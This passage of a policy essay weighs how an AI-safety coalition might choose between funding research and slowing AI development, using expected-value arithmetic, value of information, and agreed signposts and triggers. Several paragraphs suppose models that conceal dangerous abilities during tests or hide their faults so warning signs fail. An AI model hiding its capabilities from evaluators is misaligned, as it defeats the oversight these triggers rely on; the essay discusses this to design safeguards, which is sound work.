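Variety also makes a field's members less likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of five think tanks has a 30% chance of having prepared for a particular shock. If their plans are independent, the chance that at least one is ready is 83%. If all five rely on the same model of the future, it is 30%. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* acknowledges this drawback of the shared software it proposes, but its author expects the benefits to be greater and suggests that think tanks coordinate to keep their plans different.

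A single actor may still have good reasons to spread its effort. A large funder can exhaust the best opportunities in one area, and an organisation whose members can't agree may choose a mixture of plans because it limits everyone's regret. A donor may also want to feel that some of her money was well spent, but this is a weaker reason. If what matters is whether humanity succeeds, it makes no difference whether the money that helped came from her or from someone else.

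The coalition could also wait for evidence instead of choosing one plan or mixing them now. If it could learn which world was real before committing, it would choose research in A and B and slowing in C. Its expected success would then be 34.65 + 18.75 + 4.8 = 58.2%, which is 4 points more than with research alone. It should therefore give up at most 4 points by waiting.

Real evidence is less reliable. Suppose a test correctly indicates whether the world is C 80% of the time. If the coalition slows development when the result is C and funds research otherwise, its expected success is 56.3%. The test still adds about 2 points, more than the difference between any two of the original plans. But waiting is useful only if both plans remain possible. Money can be saved for later, but a chance to negotiate an agreement may disappear as the race speeds up. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The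 AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to keep as many long-term options as possible while it guards against disaster, instead of staking everything on winning the race or slowing it.

### Signs agreed in advance

The coalition can begin with research, agree on what evidence would show that the plan is failing, and prepare to slow development if that evidence appears. Planners call such evidence a signpost, and they call the level at which they will act a trigger. People may agree on what evidence would change their minds even if they can't agree on a probability today.

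A trigger can be less dramatic than people tend to imagine. Slowing becomes the best plan once evidence raises the planner's credence in C from 40% to just over 49%. By Bayes' rule, a sign about 1.5 times as likely in C as in the other worlds is enough, provided it doesn't change the relative odds of A and B. If changing plans lowers the chance of success by one percentage point, she needs a credence of about 52%, and the sign has to be about 1.6 times as likely in C.

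However, triggers need precise wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests two for governments to revise plans that assume AGI will arrive late: AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own, and more than half of AI research has been substantially automated. In the same month, April 2026, Greenblatt judged that AI could often do massive software tasks if people could easily check the results. Whether this meets the software trigger depends on whether easily checked projects count. Only the AI companies can measure the other trigger well, and the RAND report says they will probably hesitate to share such figures because of competition and how regulators might react.

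The coalition could write a more usable trigger that specifies the evidence, who judges it, the response and the deadline. For example, if two independent evaluators find that a leading model conceals dangerous abilities during tests, the members will begin limiting the size of new training runs within 60 days. The members would have to draft the necessary laws and agree on inspections beforehand, since 60 days is too short to start from nothing.

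Many existing arrangements lack a prepared response. AI companies have published if-then commitments, in which a dangerous ability triggers specified precautions. Mengesha and colleagues point out that governments need equivalents, because a company can't compel its rivals or contain a system that has spread across several countries. They rated 13 actions, almost all of which need preparation. In some of their loss-of-control scenarios, the response would fail if any one of 12 of these actions were missing. A government prepared for only half of them might therefore be little better off than one that has prepared nothing. They identify what to prepare but leave the choice of triggers to others.

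A very sensitive trigger will cause false alarms, and people may ignore it after a few of those, but a very strict one may come too late. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* warns that setting the right level is harder when everyone has a reason to keep information secret, because the sign may become visible only when it is already time to act. Countries can also disagree about where a danger threshold lies or whether anyone has crossed it, and Mengesha and colleagues note that such disagreements have obstructed joint action on climate change.

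The most worrying failure is a warning sign that doesn't appear in C, where people need it, because the dangerous systems there hide their faults. If the coalition's test detects C only half the time and still gives a false alarm in 20% of other cases, its value falls from about 2 points to 0.9. To guard against this, the coalition can require good evidence of safety before a company takes the most dangerous steps. Anthropic's 2023 rule about the pessimistic scenario followed the same principle. Companies must then wait when there is no evidence either way, which protects people in C but delays development in A and B whenever good evidence is slow to arrive.
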